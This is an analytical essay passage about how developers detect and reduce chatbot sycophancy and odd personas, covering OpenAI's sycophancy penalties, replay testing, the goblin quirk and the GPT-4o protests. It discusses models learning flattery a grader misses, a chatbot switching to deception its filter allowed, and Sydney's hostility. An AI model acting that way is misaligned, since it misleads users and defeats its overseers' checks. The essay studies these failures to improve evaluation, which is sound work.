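A developer who trains on ratings can limit their weight, as Meta did with hearts. A developer can also train against sycophancy directly. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal.

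The earlier example of the weak business plan shows what such a penalty can do. The candid reply had a primary reward of 1.0 and a user reward of 0.3, and the flattering one had 0.6 and 0.9. Suppose a grader gives the candid reply a sycophancy score of 0 and the flattering reply a score of $s$, and training subtracts $v$ times that score. With a weight of $w$ on user ratings, flattery wins when

$$w > \frac{0.4 + v\,s}{0.6}$$

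Without the penalty, the tipping point is two thirds. If $v$ is 1 and the grader gives the flattering reply 0.5, the tipping point rises to 1.5, so the candid reply wins even when user ratings have a weight of 1. But if the flattery is subtle and the grader gives it only 0.1, the tipping point is 0.83, so flattery wins at a weight of 1. Training could then replace obvious flattery with flattery that the grader doesn't detect, much as the booking chatbot switched to a deception that its filter let through.

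In early A/B tests, OpenAI found that GPT-5's main model gave sycophantic replies 69% less often than the latest GPT-4o for free users, and 75% less often for paying users. This is encouraging because the drop is large and was measured in real conversations. However, OpenAI didn't give the starting rate or say whether it measured the improvement with a separate grader from the one used in training. GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in many other ways.

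The card doesn't say whether thumbs ratings were still one of the rewards used to train the models to write replies. OpenAI did continue to train on users' choices elsewhere in GPT-5. The router, which picks which of several models answers a question, is trained partly on which replies users prefer and when they switch models.

### Tests for flattery and dependence

In May 2025 OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, and the GPT-5 system card included results from one that August. OpenAI later published formal tests for emotional reliance, but they didn't exist when GPT-5 came out.

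OpenAI ran these tests on the August model retrospectively. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the results alongside those for an October update, which OpenAI prepared with more than 170 mental health experts.

| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (lower is better) | 0.145 (GPT-4o) | 0.052 (GPT-5 main) |
| Acceptable replies, emotional reliance | 50.7% (GPT-5, August) | 97.6% (GPT-5, October) |
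| Acceptable replies, signs of psychosis or mania | 27.3% (GPT-5, August) | 92.6% (GPT-5, October) |

OpenAI built the last two tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August scores don't mean that half of GPT-5's ordinary replies encouraged dependence. Choosing cases this way makes the tests unusually hard and favours a successor trained to fix those weaknesses. Still, GPT-5 passed the launch checks in place in August despite these faults. By November, OpenAI had added both subjects to its standard pre-launch review, starting with GPT-5.1.

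Mowshowitz complained in *GPT 5.5* that such tests measure only whether the model broke a policy. A reply can comply with every policy and still be cold, preachy or slightly too admiring. The safety section of the GPT-5.5 Instant card also has no sycophancy score, so readers can't use it to check whether the improvement in GPT-5 lasted.

### Replaying and simulating conversations

Tests for known faults miss those that nobody has identified yet. OpenAI acknowledges that developers usually design tests to look for particular misbehaviour, in situations like those where it has occurred before. To get a broader sample, the company now replays real conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it took de-identified chats with the previous model, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and labelled the results automatically.

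*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares such forecasts with what happened after the release of GPT-5.4. For the kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. A set of deliberately challenging prompts predicted it 54% of the time, little better than chance.

Replay needs a lot of conversations to catch a rare persona. If the persona appears in one reply in 10,000, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ replays is

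$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^n$$

which reaches 95% at about 30,000 replays. Somebody, or some automatic grader, also has to recognise the persona when it appears.

A persona like Sydney could also be missing from the replayed conversations, because the new model writes only the last reply in a conversation that the old model conducted. If the new model would have started a quarrel at the tenth reply, the user's recorded messages don't reflect it. Outsiders also can't easily check the results because, as OpenAI points out, they generally have no access to real conversations. OpenAI has been testing whether public chat data could be a substitute.

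Developers can use simulated users to test how a chatbot behaves in a quarrel. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-6 Astra in long conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, with a simulated user responding to what the model had just written. It judged every reply from the model, whereas its standard tests judge only the last one. GPT-5.5 Instant did about as well as the model before it, and Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three subjects.

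OpenAI reports the share of acceptable replies, which doesn't show whether the bad ones cluster in a few conversations. Suppose a model has 100 conversations of 30 replies each, and 98% of the replies are acceptable. The 60 bad replies could be one slip in each of 60 conversations, or they could make up two conversations that were bad from start to finish. The second pattern looks much more like a persona. Developers should also report the share of conversations that went wrong and how late in the conversation this happened.

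Hostility towards the user is not one of the three subjects. Microsoft's cap on the length of Bing chats did not require such a test, but it prevented everyone from having long conversations, including people who were using them well.

### How OpenAI noticed the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors, a fault few people would have thought to test for.

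Users were the first to notice a problem, complaining that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1. The increase didn't look especially alarming, and the habit continued. When users and staff saw a bigger increase in GPT-5.4, OpenAI investigated again.

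This time OpenAI found that mentions of the creatures were concentrated in replies to people who had chosen "Nerdy", one of several personalities that ChatGPT offered. To find out why, it compared training replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins with replies to the same tasks that didn't. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored the creature replies higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

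The habit then spread beyond that style. Mentions rose at nearly the same relative rate in training samples without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI thinks it made this worse by reusing some of the model's own replies as examples for later training.

OpenAI doesn't mention thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings in its account, either as the cause of the quirk or as the way anyone noticed it. It also doesn't explain what it built the Nerdy reward from, so human preferences may have influenced the reward at an earlier stage. On the public evidence, attentive staff and people who wrote complaints noticed the quirk, and a reward OpenAI designed produced it, so removing user ratings from training wouldn't have prevented it.

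Ratings would have been a poor way to detect the habit anyway. As OpenAI points out, a single "little goblin" can be charming, and a user who sees one might well click thumbs-up. The habit became annoying only when people saw it repeatedly.

### Collecting complaints and comparing groups

Written complaints are more useful when they reach people who can investigate them, as happened with the goblins but not in Microsoft's pilot of Sydney. A developer can reduce the risk that complaints won't reach those people by gathering them from support tickets, forums, social media and the chats themselves, translating them, and sending any about the chatbot's manner to one team. In May 2025, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations, which should also help users report what has changed.

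Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, found 38 languages among 61,846 posts under #keep4o, a hashtag used in the protests over GPT-4o. A team that searched only in English would have missed part of the reaction. Software can miss more, given how badly a small language model did at finding feedback in chats.

Developers should count people as well as posts. The posts in Wu's study came from 6,270 accounts, about ten posts each. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 posts from 381 accounts, about four each. A few persistent users can make a complaint look common, but they may also be the only ones who describe the problem well.

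Breaking results down by group helps find where a problem is. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies and 66.7% of its goblins, so goblins were

$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} \approx 78$$

times as frequent in Nerdy replies as in the rest. An overall count could show that goblins were increasing, but this comparison told OpenAI where to look. Reporting ratings by country and language could do the same for a persona that appears mainly in some markets, provided that the developer measures each against its own baseline.

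A developer can split ratings only by categories it records. It can split them by country or subscription, but probably not by loneliness, and collecting data on loneliness would create a privacy problem. Ratings from very small groups are also noisy.

### Asking again later

In its first account of the April update, OpenAI said it would change how it used feedback so as to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This addresses the problem of people rating advice before they know how it turns out. OpenAI didn't explain how it would measure long-term satisfaction, but a developer could choose random conversations and ask the users a week or a month later whether they acted on a reply, what happened, and whether they would want that kind of reply again.

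In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, people's preference for a warm chatbot shrank over a month, which supports asking users for feedback more than once. The experiment doesn't show that asking again would reveal harm, and there are reasons to doubt that it always would.

People harmed by a chatbot may be less willing to answer a survey about it. Suppose a developer surveys 1,000 users, 200 of whom regret following the chatbot's advice. If 10% of those 200 reply and 30% of the others do, the developer gets 260 answers. Only 20 of these, or about 8%, express regret, although 20% of the users surveyed feel it.

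Some people also remain satisfied with something that is bad for them. Many of the Claude users who had adopted false beliefs still held them. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, by Wu's count, and afterward some of its longest-standing users were its most devoted defenders. A measure of long-term satisfaction would probably have counted these users as a success.

### Letting testers block a launch

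After the April update, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to stop a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some models before release. The first promise most directly addresses what went wrong in April.

The value of a tester veto depends on how good the testers are. In the invented figures used earlier for the April decision, 10 of every 100 updates are seriously sycophantic, and testers feel uneasy about half of those and a tenth of the sound ones. A strict veto would stop five sycophantic updates and nine sound ones, and let the other five sycophantic updates through. Nine needless delays may be acceptable if a delay means a week of extra testing, but not if it means abandoning the update. Mowshowitz's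 version, in which testers can hold a launch until someone explains their unease, limits the harm from needless delays.

Alpha testers are less likely to help developers detect flattery. People who volunteer to try an unfinished chatbot probably like chatbots more than most people do, and flattery can win their approval as easily as anyone else's.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI's testers have used their new authority, because a system card describes a model that the company decided to release. When OpenAI began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool, employees immediately noticed the goblins. The model had started training before anyone found the cause, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them. That response seems proportionate for a harmless quirk, but it doesn't show how OpenAI would handle a harmful persona that users loved.

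For GPT-6 Astra, the company introduced alignment tests that can block a model even from internal use. It added them because of the model's cyber capabilities and ability to act on its own, so the tests aren't evidence that an objection to a chatbot's personality would stop a launch.

### The protests over GPT-4o

Giving testers more power takes some away from users, and many GPT-4o users thought they already had too little. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most people. Users protested, and within days OpenAI restored it as an option for paying customers. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February.

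The second wave of protest was larger than the first. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that users were planning demonstrations at OpenAI's headquarters and in other cities, and the #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust". *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that other users tried to build their own versions of the model.

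Lai found signs of attachment to the model in about 27% of the August posts and reliance on it for work or similar tasks in about 13%. One user who had treated GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business described its sudden removal as a huge blow. Of the posts in Wu's larger collection that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship and 28% mentioned the lack of an equivalent replacement. A smaller OpenAI model sorted the posts, so these shares are approximate.

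OpenAI learned something from the protests that its tests apparently hadn't shown. OpenAI (2026) said that it had restored GPT-4o after hearing that people needed more time to move their creative work and preferred the model's warmth, and that this feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Listening to users is useful in practice because they do things with a chatbot that its developer hasn't imagined, and they notice when those things stop working.

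Many protesters also objected on principle. Lai quotes a user who compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent" who takes away a child's plate and claims to know what the child wants. About 29% of the posts in Wu's collection that gave reasons appealed to users' rights or the legitimacy of the decision. On this view, a company that overrules its users because it considers a persona unhealthy puts its own taste above theirs. Some staff did have strong opinions. Wu quotes an OpenAI employee, known as Roon, who wrote that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it would die soon.

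A developer that worries about a persona harming one user in a thousand can't dismiss the protesters' preference simply because few users share it. OpenAI said in January that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. But GPT-4o was no longer the default, so that figure counts only people who went out of their way to select it. Even 0.1% of 100 million users would be 100,000 people.

Another reply is that the attachment itself is the problem. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to resist its retirement, and interprets the protests as grief over a lost attachment. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) adds that a chatbot's behaviour becomes harder to regulate once many people are attached to it. If that is right, developers should test for dependence before launch, when correcting the persona will upset fewer people.

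Taken too far, though, this reply would make users' testimony worthless, because their opinion would count less the more they valued a model. The reply needs evidence that attached users are worse off. Kirk and colleagues saw a possible sign of dependence in users whose sadness at parting rises as their liking falls. The protesters don't clearly fit that pattern, because they still said they liked GPT-4o. But they wrote their posts for a public campaign, so the posts may not reflect what they feel in private.

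It is also unclear how much of the anger was about losing a sycophantic model. A commenter in *Adam Newgas's Shortform*, a thread on the LessWrong forum, agreed that OpenAI had reduced sycophancy and then received many complaints, but blamed much of the trouble on a botched launch that gave users tighter limits and weaker models.

The objection to paternalism is strongest when users know what they are choosing and bear the consequences themselves. An adult who wants a warm, chatty assistant for writing stories meets both conditions. Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel may meet neither, since Cheng and colleagues' participants often mistook flattery for objectivity and became less willing to make up with the other person. A developer can therefore let users choose the chatbot's tone without making the honesty of its advice depend on their approval.

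OpenAI has partly done this by letting people choose a friendly style and adjust warmth and enthusiasm. Such options are worth testing carefully because, in the goblin case, a reward meant for one optional style changed how the model wrote for people who had never selected it.

OpenAI could also listen to the protesters without training on their ratings. Users had explained in words what they were losing, so OpenAI could restore a model, give longer notice or add a setting for warmth. It couldn't have learned from a thumbs-up which of these they needed.
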